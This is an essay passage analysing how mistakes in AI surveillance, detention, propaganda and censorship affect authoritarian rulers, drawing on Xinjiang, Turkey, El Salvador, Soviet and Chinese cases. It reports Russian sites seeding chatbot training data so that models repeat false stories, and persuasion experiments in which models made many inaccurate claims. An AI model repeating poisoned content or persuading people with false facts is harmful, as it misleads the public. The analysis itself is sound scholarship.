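In the task closest to political surveillance, models had to identify the members of a protest. The best score was 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards precision and recall and subtracts for wrong names. GPT-6 Astra refused to begin, citing the sensitivity of political participation. Each model tried each task only once, so small differences between models mean little, but all sixteen failed to find perpetrators. The crimes had already happened, and finding people who have not acted yet, as rulers often want to do, is presumably harder.

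Models do much better when the evidence clearly points to one answer. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News from profiles with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly identified 226 (67 percent recall) and misidentified 25 (90 percent precision). Each search took minutes, compared with the hours an investigator could need, and cost between $1 and $4. In a separate version of the test that allowed only one wrong answer in a hundred, AI still identified 45 percent of users, compared with 0.1 percent for an older technique.

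These users had publicly linked their real identities to their accounts before the researchers edited the profiles, so they were probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. Each profile also had a true match for the agent to find. Lermen and colleagues point out that when a true match is unlikely, most guesses will be wrong. If only one profile in a hundred had a match, and the agent wrongly named somebody for 7.4 percent of the profiles, as it did in the test, the share of its identifications that were correct would fall from 90 to about 8 percent.

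The same caution applies to guessing people's politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, guessed whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from their comments on other subjects. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.80, while random guessing would score 0.5. But the sample was almost evenly split, with 993 Republicans and 999 Democrats. If a ruler used the model to look for supporters of a movement backed by 1 percent of the population, and it classified 80 percent of both supporters and non-supporters correctly, only about 4 percent of the people it flagged would be supporters. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial filter for harmful text, accounts for the rarity of real targets by also reporting precision for cases where 1, 5 or 10 percent of texts are harmful.

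*LEGION* (2026) tested whether AI agents could find traces of attacks on computer systems, where the signals are faint and there is a lot of noise. The agents found 82 to 88 percent of the technical traces, and 61 to 72 percent of the traces they reported were real. These rates would be excellent for political surveillance, but agents may not achieve them there. Intruders' traces differ from normal activity in ways that specialists have studied for decades, while a dissident planning a meeting may leave the same records as somebody planning a birthday party.

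A ruler in late 2026 could therefore use language models to identify people for whom there is already a name, a number or a detailed profile, and this would be far cheaper than using investigators. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to let the models decide who in a city is dangerous, because investigators would have to spend their time finding out that the names the models supplied were wrong.

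### Errors that nobody sees

Semenov and Dorofeev could score the answers because they had written the crimes into the simulation. They note that real deployments lack the ground truth needed to score a model's conclusions. A ruler therefore has very little idea how well a surveillance system works.

Misses are almost invisible, because nobody investigates people whom the system has not flagged, and a ruler usually learns of a miss when the plotter acts. If the police find 50 plotters, they can't tell whether there were 55 or 500. Checking a sample of unflagged people would reveal little. Suppose the system in the example found only 50 of the 100 threats, and investigators then doubled their workload by examining 10,000 unflagged people at random. They would have about a 60 percent chance of finding no plotters, and might conclude that the system was working well.

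False positives stay hidden for a different reason. If months of surveillance turn up nothing, the person might be harmless or just careful. An officer who clears someone risks blame if that person later joins a plot, but risks nothing by leaving the name on the list. Officers are therefore likely to remove few names, and the people who remain can look like confirmed threats. There seem to be no reliable figures on how often security services clear the people they flag.

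Separate pieces of evidence can also reflect the same mistake. In the SKYNET case, Zaidan's reporting could explain both his high score and his watch list entry, but an analyst might have thought they confirmed each other.

Anastasopoulos and Lian, drawing on the economist Timur Kuran, argue that citizens who believe the state is watching feign loyalty. A ruler who relies on measures of obedience then underestimates discontent. Fear makes people behave, but it also makes the data that the system learns from less accurate.

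Hidden errors may do the ruler little harm at first, but they make it harder to notice when the system stops working. An evaluator should therefore be skeptical of any accuracy figure from the operator of such a system, even if the operator is honest.

### Surveillance and unrest in China and Poland

Even surveillance that barely works can help keep a ruler safe, because people may stay at home for fear of it. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether the guard is looking. Studies of unrest measure this deterrent effect together with surveillance's other effects.

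The best evidence that AI surveillance helps a ruler comes from China. Beraja and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020, counting protests, demands and threats, and searched about 3 million government contracts for facial recognition purchases. Police and other security agencies bought more of the technology after unrest, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. The researchers instead used weather that makes unrest more likely in a district when people are already protesting elsewhere in the country. They tested whether this weather had a smaller effect on unrest where the police had previously bought more AI.

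An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) in the stock of police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. When police had bought cameras along with the AI, the same increase in the two combined cut it by at least half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments. Although the weather was random, the purchases were not, so places that bought more may have differed in some other way. The estimate for AI alone is also imprecise, and falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance in two of its four versions.

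The study does not show whether the technology worked by finding the right people or by frightening everyone. Cameras without facial recognition had no effect, which is weak evidence that fear was not the only cause, since people can see a camera but not its software. Either way, the authorities reduced unrest with systems that must have made many mistakes. The data end in 2020, before the protests of late 2022, so they cannot rule out that anger was building more slowly.

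Evidence from communist Poland points the other way, though less strongly than it first seemed to. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2024) correct their 2022 study of Upper Silesia, a mining and industrial region. They compared the number of secret police officers in each municipality with strikes by the Solidarity trade union from 1980 to 1986. Officers may have gone where trouble was likely, so the study used the secret police's success in turning local priests into informers to estimate the officers' effect. The Church decided where priests served, and a priest who could be pressured made it easier to recruit other informers there.

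Without other controls, each additional officer raised protest by 0.18 standard deviations. The original article had included its control variables in only one of the two stages of the calculation. Correcting this reduces the estimate to 0.04, which is no longer statistically significant. Hager and Krakowski reply that the corrected analysis has few observations and is only one of several. Another analysis followed the same municipalities over time, and in it each additional officer was associated with a rise of 0.16. That comparison controls for lasting differences between places, but officers may have arrived because protest was growing.

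Their other finding still held after the correction. Each additional officer was associated with about 0.17 standard deviations less sabotage of the supposedly voluntary Saturday work that the state demanded. Surveillance may thus have suppressed quiet disobedience without reducing open protest, and may even have encouraged protest. Dissidents recalled their anger at being spied on, and some protested partly to prove to suspicious friends that they were not informers.

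That second motive depends on human spies. Cameras do not make people wonder which of their friends is reporting on them, and using them does not require priests to betray confessions. AI surveillance may therefore provoke less resentment than the Polish kind. But only a study that recorded whom the police wrongly watched, and whether those people found out, could measure the effect of the mistakes themselves.

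## Detaining people on weak evidence

In the week of June 19 to 25, 2017, the policing platform in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for camps that held Uyghurs and other Muslims without charge or trial, and criminally detained another 706. They therefore detained about two-thirds of the people flagged, whereas surveillance of the wrong person mostly wastes investigators' time. The figures come from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), a confidential document for local officials and one of the leaks behind ICIJ's *China Cables*.

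### What officials in Xinjiang did with the flags

| What happened | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. Some regional subtotals in the English translation don't add up either, so small gaps mean little. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials thought almost everyone flagged deserved detention or internment. That is true if we count the 5,508 people they were "temporarily unable" to detain as people they wanted to detain, which brings the share to 90 percent.

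A share this high could mean that the platform was very accurate, or that nobody seriously checked its flags. The bulletin lists six problems with the flags: some people had moved away, some used phones not registered in their real names, some used other people's identity documents, some were dead while somebody else used their papers, officials could find no trace of others, and public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". None of these problems is that a flagged person turned out to be harmless, and the bulletin gives no number for people whom officials investigated and cleared.

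Officials in Xinjiang had orders to treat a suspicion they couldn't confirm as more serious, where an investigator would normally trust it less. The bulletin describes people who are difficult to check as "risks within risks" and orders a search for them, even if the person appears to be dead or not to exist. A clerk's typing error could therefore start a search for someone who doesn't exist, and the longer the search failed, the more suspicious that person would seem.

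Officials also had to take harsher measures against people the platform had given more tags, or labels, and to enter details of anyone they considered unreliable. Anyone they wrongly marked as unreliable would then have a worse record the next time the platform ran.

A flag that could send a farmer to a camp had milder consequences for people with a position in the state. A public official who had broken no regulation could settle the matter with their employer and write a guarantee, and a student would receive "criticism and education". Perhaps the authorities wanted to avoid disrupting government offices and alarming their staff, or perhaps officials and students had institutions that could vouch for them.

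Much of this was policy, not error. A ruler who wants to intern a large part of a minority loses little when the platform flags a harmless member of it, so the platform could be very inaccurate and still serve its owners' purpose. The bulletin was mainly concerned with people whom officials had failed to find. Bad matches did cause trouble for the staff who checked the flags, though, and the bulletin complained of a "fearful mood" and "mediocre handling" in that work.

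### Admitted mistakes in Turkey and El Salvador

Authorities in Turkey and El Salvador have admitted specific numbers of mistakes, so it is possible to ask what those mistakes cost their rulers.

In early 2016 Turkey's intelligence agency gained access to the server of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, apparently because it believed that only followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen used it. Part of the army attempted a coup that July, and the government blamed Gülen's movement. Prosecutors charged thousands of suspected ByLock users with belonging to a terrorist organisation. According to Statewatch, a civil liberties group, the state purged or arrested more than 90,000 people for allegedly using the app.

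One of them was Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher in the city of Kayseri. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the police identified him as a ByLock user in a report that did not explain how they had reached that conclusion. He told them he had never heard of the app. Turkish courts convicted him anyway, mainly because the police had listed him as a user. They also cited his union membership and his account at a bank linked to the movement, which he said he had opened to receive his pay for a school project.

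Some people on the list had never used ByLock. In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that other apps had redirected 11,480 people's phones to ByLock's server without their knowledge. The authorities identified about 100,000 users in total, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling*, so by the state's own account roughly one listing in ten was wrong.

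Other people may have used the app without knowingly joining a terrorist organisation. Nobody knows how many, because Turkish courts treated using it as almost automatic proof of membership. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that this violated the ban on punishment without law, and by 16 to 1 that Yalçınkaya's trial was unfair, according to its press release, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). Without declaring him innocent, the judges objected that the Turkish courts had not established his intent or given him a proper chance to challenge the data.

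The ruling came seven years after the arrest, and the judges awarded Yalçınkaya no damages. *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023) notes that about 8,500 similar applications were already waiting. MLSA's *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 'ByLock' cases* reports that in late 2025 the court found violations in the cases of another 2,440 people. Turkey's justice minister responded to the 2023 judgment by accusing the court of bias. President Erdoğan, whom the coup plotters had tried to overthrow, won elections in 2018 and 2023. The purge must have harmed the state to some extent, since a single decree removed 28,163 employees of the education ministry, but the mistakes on the ByLock list account for only part of that harm.

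El Salvador has detained far more people relative to its size. In March 2022, after a surge in gang killings, President Nayib Bukele's government declared a state of exception that suspended detainees' rights to have a lawyer and to know why the police had arrested them. Congress, where Bukele's party has a majority, extended it for the 55th time in September 2026, according to Prensa Libre's *Vigente desde 2022* (2026). The police had detained more than 96,000 people by late October, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Escepticismo por plan de Bukele para liberar a 50% de colaboradores* (2026).

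Bukele has acknowledged releasing about 8,000 detainees, whom members of the cabinet call a "margin of error", according to La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos*. They make up 9 percent of the 93,000 detainees in the official count of October 20. Socorro Jurídico, a legal aid group, believes a third of the detainees are innocent. Prosecutors reported about 10,500 convictions and 244 acquittals, but the courts can't yet settle how many are innocent because nearly 90 percent of detainees had no verdict.

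The number of innocent people detained also depends on how guilt is defined. In October 2026 Bukele announced a plan to release up to half of the prisoners, focusing on people who had collaborated with gangs, as ABC News' *El Salvador's Bukele unveils plan to free up to 50% arrested* (2026) reports. La Nación gives a much lower figure of about 5,000 for the early releases under consideration. A "collaborator" can be a lookout or someone who paid a gang that was extorting them. Bukele said that arresting everybody who had collaborated would mean arresting 20 percent of the population. Human rights groups have documented at least 575 deaths in custody.

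None of this seems to have hurt Bukele's popularity. *Así ven los salvadoreños a Nayib Bukele luego de siete años* (Benavides, 2026) reports a university poll in which 87.8 percent approved of him, mainly because of security. Diario El Mundo's *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población* (2026) reports 94 percent approval in a CID Gallup poll two weeks after the release plan. In a third poll, from early December, 88.1 percent approved and 8.7 percent disapproved. In *Latest poll results in El Salvador*, Muth (2026) sees no backlash over the government's human rights abuses.

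People may hesitate to criticise a president to a pollster when the police can arrest them without giving a reason. But Muth notes that approval has stayed between 80 and 90 percent since Bukele took office, almost three years before the emergency, so fear of arrest cannot explain all of his support. Salvadorans also badly wanted less violence, and the official homicide rate fell from more than 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 1.3 in 2025, although the government no longer counts killings by police, murders in prison or bodies in unmarked graves.

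The errors also affect too few people to outweigh that benefit politically. If a third of 93,000 detainees are innocent, 31,000 people were wrongly detained. If ten friends and relatives of each turned against Bukele, he would lose about 310,000 supporters, or 5 percent of a population of around six million. And if the arrests have helped Bukele overall with only two in three correct, then a wrongful arrest harms him at most twice as much as a correct one helps him.

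### Why worse information can mean more repression

A ruler who fears a revolt may arrest more people when information is poor, whereas a cautious official would arrest fewer. In the model by Gregory and colleagues, the ruler keeps repressing people until the share of enemies is too low for a revolt to succeed.

Call the share of enemies a, the limit t and the precision of the police's labels p. Repressing a share m of the population removes p × m enemies and leaves a population of 1 − m. The revolt is just prevented when

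(a − p × m) / (1 − m) = t, which gives m = (a − t) / (p − t).

Lower precision makes the denominator smaller, so the ruler has to repress more people. The table shows the result when 20 percent of the population are enemies and the limit is 15 percent. Accuracy is the chance that the police label any one person correctly.

| Accuracy | Precision | Share of population repressed | Innocent people, as share of population |
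|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.9% | 0% |
| 90% | 69% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 50% | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 37% | 22.9% | 14.5% |
| 60% | 27% | 40.7% | 29.6% |

When accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent, the share of people repressed rises from about 9 to 23 percent, and the number of innocent victims rises fivefold. This is partly because removing an innocent person shrinks the population without making it more loyal. Below about 59 percent accuracy, the ruler could repress everyone the police labelled an enemy and still face a revolt.

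Better information therefore reduces the number of victims once a ruler has decided to repress. But the ruler in Gregory and colleagues' model can hold elections instead, and higher accuracy makes repression more attractive than before compared with elections, because it reduces the overall burden of repression on the ruler. Accurate AI could lead a ruler who already represses to imprison fewer people, and lead a ruler who would otherwise have held elections to start imprisoning people.

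The model's key assumption is that repressing an innocent person is no worse for the ruler than repressing an enemy, so mistakes matter only because the police have to process more people. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that repression might also frighten potential enemies or create new ones. They take Stalin's secrecy as a sign that he feared creating new enemies. The police made arrests at night where possible and told relatives of executed prisoners that they were serving sentences. The secrecy was far from complete, since relatives sent the prosecutor's office 50,000 to 60,000 letters of protest a month.

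Adding new enemies to the example changes the result greatly only when accuracy is low. At 70 percent accuracy, repressing everybody labelled an enemy would no longer prevent the revolt if one other person turned against the ruler for every seven innocent victims. At 90 percent accuracy, the campaign would still succeed if one other person turned for every innocent victim, although it would have to cover 21 percent of the population instead of 9. A ruler with an inaccurate system therefore makes many more mistakes and can tolerate much less anger from each one.

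Soviet history fits the model loosely. In 1930 the police went after kulaks, better-off peasants whom local people could recognise by their land and livestock. By May they had executed or imprisoned about 65,000, close to Moscow's limit of 60,000, and the Politburo complained when officials targeted poorer peasants by mistake. The orders of 1937 named vague groups such as "socially dangerous elements". The police relied on denunciations and torture, and they executed or imprisoned more than ten times as many people over a longer period. They executed or imprisoned about a third of the people arrested in 1930 and 85 percent of those arrested in 1937.

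But Stalin also believed that he had more enemies in 1937, which would have increased the numbers even if the information had been just as good. Gregory and colleagues do not claim that three campaigns in one country prove their model. Their ratings of the information are also open to doubt. They rate it as extremely good in the campaigns against ethnic minorities because passports recorded nationality, but they mention in a footnote that the police in the Perm region arrested 4,142 people in the campaign against Germans, and only 390 of them were German.

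Stalin and his police chief, Ezhov, were unusually explicit about how many mistakes they would accept. Ezhov told officers that it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to escape, which implies a break-even precision of about 9 percent. Stalin went further and said the goal would be achieved if only 5 percent of those killed were enemies. In the model, such a campaign would defeat its own purpose unless enemies made up less than 5 percent of the population, because otherwise the people killed would be more loyal, on average, than the survivors.

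### Whether punishing the innocent weakens obedience

Even people who aren't angry about a wrongful arrest may conclude from it that if the police are likely to punish them whatever they do, they have less to lose by disobeying.

Economists express this with a simple formula. Suppose disobeying brings a person a gain g and the penalty is f. Let e₁ be the share of obedient people whom the state punishes anyway, and e₂ the share of disobedient people who escape. Someone who obeys loses e₁ × f on average. Someone who disobeys gains g but loses (1 − e₂) × f. Obeying is the better choice only if

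g < f × (1 − e₁ − e₂).

If breaking a rule gains a person 30 and the penalty is 100, the threat of punishment works even when half of the offenders escape, because the expected penalty is 50. If the state also punishes a quarter of the people who obey, obeying lowers a person's expected penalty by only 25, which is less than the gain, and the threat fails. Wrongful punishment weakens the threat as much as an equal rate of escape does. People who dislike risk should react more strongly to wrongful punishment, because it makes obeying risky too.

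Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this with 192 students in Milan. Each student decided whether to steal €10 from a stranger, knowing how likely those who stole and those who didn't were to be fined €10. In the first study, 48 students made the decision repeatedly under different error rates. In the second, the other 144 made it once.

| Honest students fined | Thieves who escaped | Students who stole, first study | Students who stole, second study |
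|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29% | not tested |
| None | Half | 81% | 75% |
| Half | None | 87% | 92% |
| A quarter | A quarter | 77% | not tested |

Wrongful fines more than doubled theft, but the experiment's design made a large increase likely. When there were no errors, a thief gained €10 and always paid a €10 fine, so stealing broke even and any error made it more profitable than honesty. According to the formula, a €100 fine would have kept theft unprofitable even if half of the honest students had to pay it. Police states threaten penalties far larger than what most people could gain by handing out leaflets.

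Fining honest students increased theft somewhat more than letting thieves escape did, clearly in the second study but only marginally in the first. The possibility of ending up with nothing seems to explain this better than resentment of injustice does. Rizzolli and Stanca also ran versions in which students started with nothing or with €20. In the second study, 92 and 94 percent stole in the two versions where a student could end up with nothing, compared with 75 and 78 percent in the two where that was impossible. After accounting for this possibility, the researchers found that the kind of error made no clear difference to theft.

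Isaac Ehrlich argued in 1982 that punishing an innocent person can strengthen deterrence if other people believe the person was guilty, because they see a conviction and conclude that offenders rarely escape. Rizzolli and Stanca describe this as one of two objections to the idea that wrongful punishment weakens deterrence. Ehrlich's argument seems particularly relevant to a dictatorship, where the ruler controls the news and the neighbours may be unable to find out what an arrested person did.

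Henrik Lando objected in 2006 that mistakes about who committed a crime give nobody a reason to disobey. If a bomb goes off and the police arrest the wrong person, that person could be anyone, including somebody who is planning a different crime. People who obey and people who don't therefore face the same risk, and e₁ drops out of the formula. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* that this holds only in very limited circumstances or under unlikely assumptions. Lando's objection also would not cover someone whose phone an app had redirected to ByLock's server, because that person was punished for an act that never took place.

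An experiment with students can isolate the effect of wrongful punishment. This is nearly impossible in a real country, where convictions may rise because there is more crime or because the police catch more offenders or more innocent people. The experiment shows that people respond to the incentive, but not how strongly they would respond to a secret police force whose error rates they don't know, or how they would react if the penalty were a camp. The students also made their choices alone and could not organise a protest, so the study doesn't test whether wrongful arrests provoke revolt.

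The formula suggests that the effect on a whole country is usually small. In the earlier example of a surveillance system in a region of a million people, e₁ would be only 1 percent even if the police punished all 9,999 harmless people it flagged. In El Salvador, 31,000 innocent detainees would be about half a percent of the population. Offenders who escape are likely to weaken deterrence far more. But the effect can be large in a village or neighbourhood where the police arrest a third of the young men, because e₁ there could approach 30 percent, which a national average would not show.

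### When automatic restrictions fed protest

China's Health Code shows what can happen when a state restricts a large share of the people who obey it. During the pandemic, it gave residents a green, yellow or red status, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, some people received a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly gave bank customers red codes to stop them from travelling to a protest about their savings. Although this was deliberate abuse rather than an error, it gave everybody else a reason to doubt their own codes.

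In October 2022, banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. The next month, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which let them protest without writing anything the authorities had banned. On December 7, the government announced its broadest easing of COVID restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

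Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the protests to the calibration dilemma. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the anger came from wrong codes rather than from the strained economy or from lockdowns, which confined people regardless of their codes.

Still, a comparison with the other cases suggests why these restrictions hurt the government so much. Most Salvadorans have never been in prison and feel safer because other people are. Chinese lockdowns confined people who would otherwise have had little reason to protest, and following the rules did not protect them. When the state confines everyone in a building, e₁ is 100 percent, and no penalty, however harsh, can make people better off obeying.

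Ehrlich's argument also fails in this situation. When a man is arrested as a gang member or a coup plotter, his neighbours may assume he did something, but people locked in together because of a virus know that their neighbours did nothing wrong. They also have the same complaint at the same time and know who is responsible for it, whereas the family of a wrongly arrested man usually has to argue his case alone.

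By late 2022 many people may also have seen less benefit in the restrictions, and officials were starting to call the latest variant weaker. In El Salvador the benefit was still obvious to most voters after four years.

Even so, China's leaders stayed in power after the protests led them to abandon a policy. Officials can change a red code to green overnight, and the leaders could lift most restrictions within days and give many protesters what they wanted. A ruler who has wrongly imprisoned or killed people does not have that option, and people released from a camp will remember who put them there.

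## Propaganda and censorship

A ruler can use much less reliable AI to write propaganda than to choose people for arrest, because readers usually forget a bad post within a minute, while a person wrongly arrested may hate the ruler for years. The exception is an official announcement that everyone acts on at once. The effects of censorship errors vary more, since deleting one harmless post annoys its author but blocking a popular app can annoy millions.

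An error in propaganda is a message that the ruler would not have sent if they had known how people would respond. It may contain a falsehood that readers can check, be so clumsy that they laugh at it, or go unread. A lie that people believe is not an error in this sense, however much it harms them.

### Why one bad message costs so little

Governments produced propaganda in enormous quantities before AI could write it. *Chinese government wields fake social media posts against collective action, study finds* (Powell, 2016) describes an estimate by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts that the Chinese government was faking 448 million social media posts a year. The posts appeared under the names of seemingly ordinary people and aimed to distract readers. There were about 1.2 million a day, so a badly written post was only one among many and was seen by a few readers.

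AI makes failed propaganda even cheaper. Suppose that distracting one reader from a scandal is worth $5 to a ruler. If a person charges $1 to write a post, one post in five has to work for the ruler to break even. If AI writes it for one cent, one in 500 is enough. Suppose also that one AI post in a thousand is clumsy enough to turn a reader against the ruler, costing the ruler $5. The ruler still breaks even if three posts in a thousand work and the other 99.7 percent achieve nothing or do harm.

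This assumes that the failures are independent. If one model runs thousands of accounts and they all post the same mistake, such as a chatbot's apology that it cannot fulfil a request, anyone can find the whole network by searching for the wording. The ruler may then lose all the accounts at once.

One large automated campaign had very few readers. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, copies and translates Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but its main English-language site averaged only 955 visitors a month.

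But the sites may not need human readers. In NewsGuard's test, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard asked specifically about those stories, so the rate for ordinary questions would be far lower. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts says that Russia has been putting websites online so that AI developers will collect them as training data.

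Ordinary state media can have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reports on an audit of 6,051 prompts across 37 countries, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favorably in the local language than in English. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) gives one likely reason, which is that Baidu Baike, a government-backed Chinese encyclopedia, has more than 27 million entries, while Chinese-language Wikipedia has 1.3 million. An evaluator who counts only clicks and followers will miss this effect.

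### Persuading people with wrong facts

Rulers may also want to change people's minds, which is harder than distracting them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested how well AI does this in conversation. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

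The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and the average effect across the conditions tested was 9.4 points. About 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Conversation also had a larger effect than a 200-word written message, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5.

The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with facts, or with claims that sounded like facts. Models told to use facts and evidence had a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The researchers tested an AI model's ratings against those of professional fact-checkers, then used the model to check 466,769 of the claims. It rated 81 percent as accurate, but accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was higher.

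| Change to the model | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to make facts up | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

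The second and third rows are for open models that the researchers had trained for ordinary conversation, and the last row is for one large open model. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

So a propaganda chatbot could get nearly a third of its facts wrong and still be unusually persuasive. The wrong facts don't seem to be what persuades people, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and perhaps a model that has to produce 22 of them in nine minutes runs out of true ones. The third row of the table shows that a model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive.

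These results probably overstate what a ruler could achieve. The participants were paid, and nobody knows how many people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a machine. In the interview with Truex, Pan doubts that the effects would carry over to an election, where many parties use the same tools and voters have limited attention. That objection is weaker in a country where the ruler has silenced the other parties. But people there may already distrust anything that sounds official, and a chatbot cannot easily persuade them that bread is cheap when they know what they paid for it.

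### Propaganda that nobody believes

Propaganda may help a ruler even if nobody believes it. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in 2015 that governments often use it to show their strength, since a weak government could not put the same message in every newspaper and classroom. People who find the message ridiculous may still conclude that resistance is dangerous. Huang surveyed Chinese students and found that those with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but were more likely to think that the government could keep control and less willing to take part in dissent.

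If Huang is right, a ruler can tolerate almost any mistake in the content of such propaganda. It would be much worse if a television channel stopped broadcasting it, because viewers might think the ruler was losing control.

Huang's later experiments in China found that crude, heavy-handed propaganda still made people less willing to protest, but also lowered their opinion of the government. People obey while they are afraid, but the ruler has fewer supporters left if the fear fades. Clumsy messages could therefore do harm that a ruler who counts only protests would not notice for years.

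AI could also make this kind of propaganda less effective by making it cheap. In Huang's theory, the message shows strength because a weak government could not pay for it. If anyone can produce a million posts for a few thousand dollars, the posts are little evidence of who is in charge. Propaganda in every classroom would still show strength, because it requires control over the teachers or whatever replaces them.

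### The announcement that opened the Berlin Wall

On the evening of November 9, 1989, Günter Schabowski, a spokesman for East Germany's ruling party, gave a live televised press conference in East Berlin. The party's leader, Egon Krenz, had handed him a note about new travel rules. The government meant to announce them the next morning, when people could start applying for visas at police offices. Schabowski had missed the discussion of the rules and did not know the announcement was supposed to wait.

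Shortly before seven, Schabowski read out that citizens could apply for private trips abroad without meeting the old conditions. A journalist asked when this would take effect. Schabowski looked through his papers and answered that, as far as he knew, it was effective immediately.

News agencies soon reported that the border was open, and many East Germans heard it on West German television. Thousands of people walked to the crossing points, where the guards had no orders to let them through. At Bornholmer Strasse, the officer in charge, Harald Jäger, kept calling his superiors but got no useful instructions. At about 11:30 p.m. he had the barrier opened. Other crossings opened during the night, and East Germany ceased to exist less than a year later.

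The regime already faced mass protests at home, and tens of thousands of citizens were leaving through neighboring countries. Schabowski's mistake was only one cause of its collapse, but it took away the regime's chance to open the border gradually and on its own terms.

The wrong date drew crowds to the border because it came from an official whom people had reason to believe, and they all heard it on the same evening. Each of them could also expect others to go. The crowds were there before anyone could have issued a correction. The same mistake in one of a million anonymous posts would have done no harm.

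A mistaken announcement about bank withdrawals, a curfew or conscription could have a similar effect. If an AI system wrote ten official announcements a day and made a serious mistake in one out of 10,000, it would make one about every three years, even though that error rate would be excellent for social media posts. Most of these mistakes would probably do little damage, because few would come at a moment as tense as that November, but the ruler could not know in advance which ones would do serious damage.

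### Deleting too much and too little

Censorship can fail by removing something harmless or by leaving up something that hurts the ruler. Pan gives Truex an example of the first kind. Pan was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to find ticket prices and opening times for relatives' visit to a section of the Great Wall. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the whole conversation disappeared. This was a nuisance for Pan but did the Chinese government practically no harm.

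Such mistakes are common because much of the filtering is simple. Platforms' software generally checks every post against a list of keywords, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*. In 2022 Microsoft's Bing withheld search suggestions that the Chinese government considered sensitive, even from users in the United States and Canada.

Suppose people write a million posts a day and the ruler wants to remove 1,000 of them. A filter catches 90 percent of those and wrongly deletes 1 percent of the rest. It removes 900 forbidden posts and 9,990 harmless ones, a precision of about 8 percent. By the break-even rule, the filter is still worthwhile if leaving up a forbidden post hurts the ruler more than about 11 times as much as deleting a harmless one.

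A wrong deletion does more damage if people notice it. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) cites an argument that people think worse of a government when they detect censorship, because it suggests that the government cannot deal with the underlying problem. Chatbots can make censorship harder to notice, because users don't know what answer they would otherwise have received. Global Voices (2025) reports that the search engine Baidu and the social media platform Weibo have both built in DeepSeek, which does not produce content outside the limits set by the state.

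Most of the posts that a filter misses do little damage either, because few people read them and censors can still delete them later. Researchers who tracked deletions on Weibo in the early 2010s found that nearly 90 percent happened within a day of posting. That is fast enough to contain a complaint about corruption, but too slow to stop a call to gather in the main square that evening. As with Schabowski's announcement, the harm depends mainly on what readers do next and how many act together.

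A ruler who judges posts one at a time can therefore tolerate deleting too many. The same reasoning does not apply to blocking a whole service.

### Blocking a service that people use every day

China blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. Whatever its target, the block also affected millions of people who used the app for photos of friends and celebrities. Researchers counted the daily number of people whose Instagram posts were tagged with locations in mainland China. It fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it, a drop of about 47 percent.

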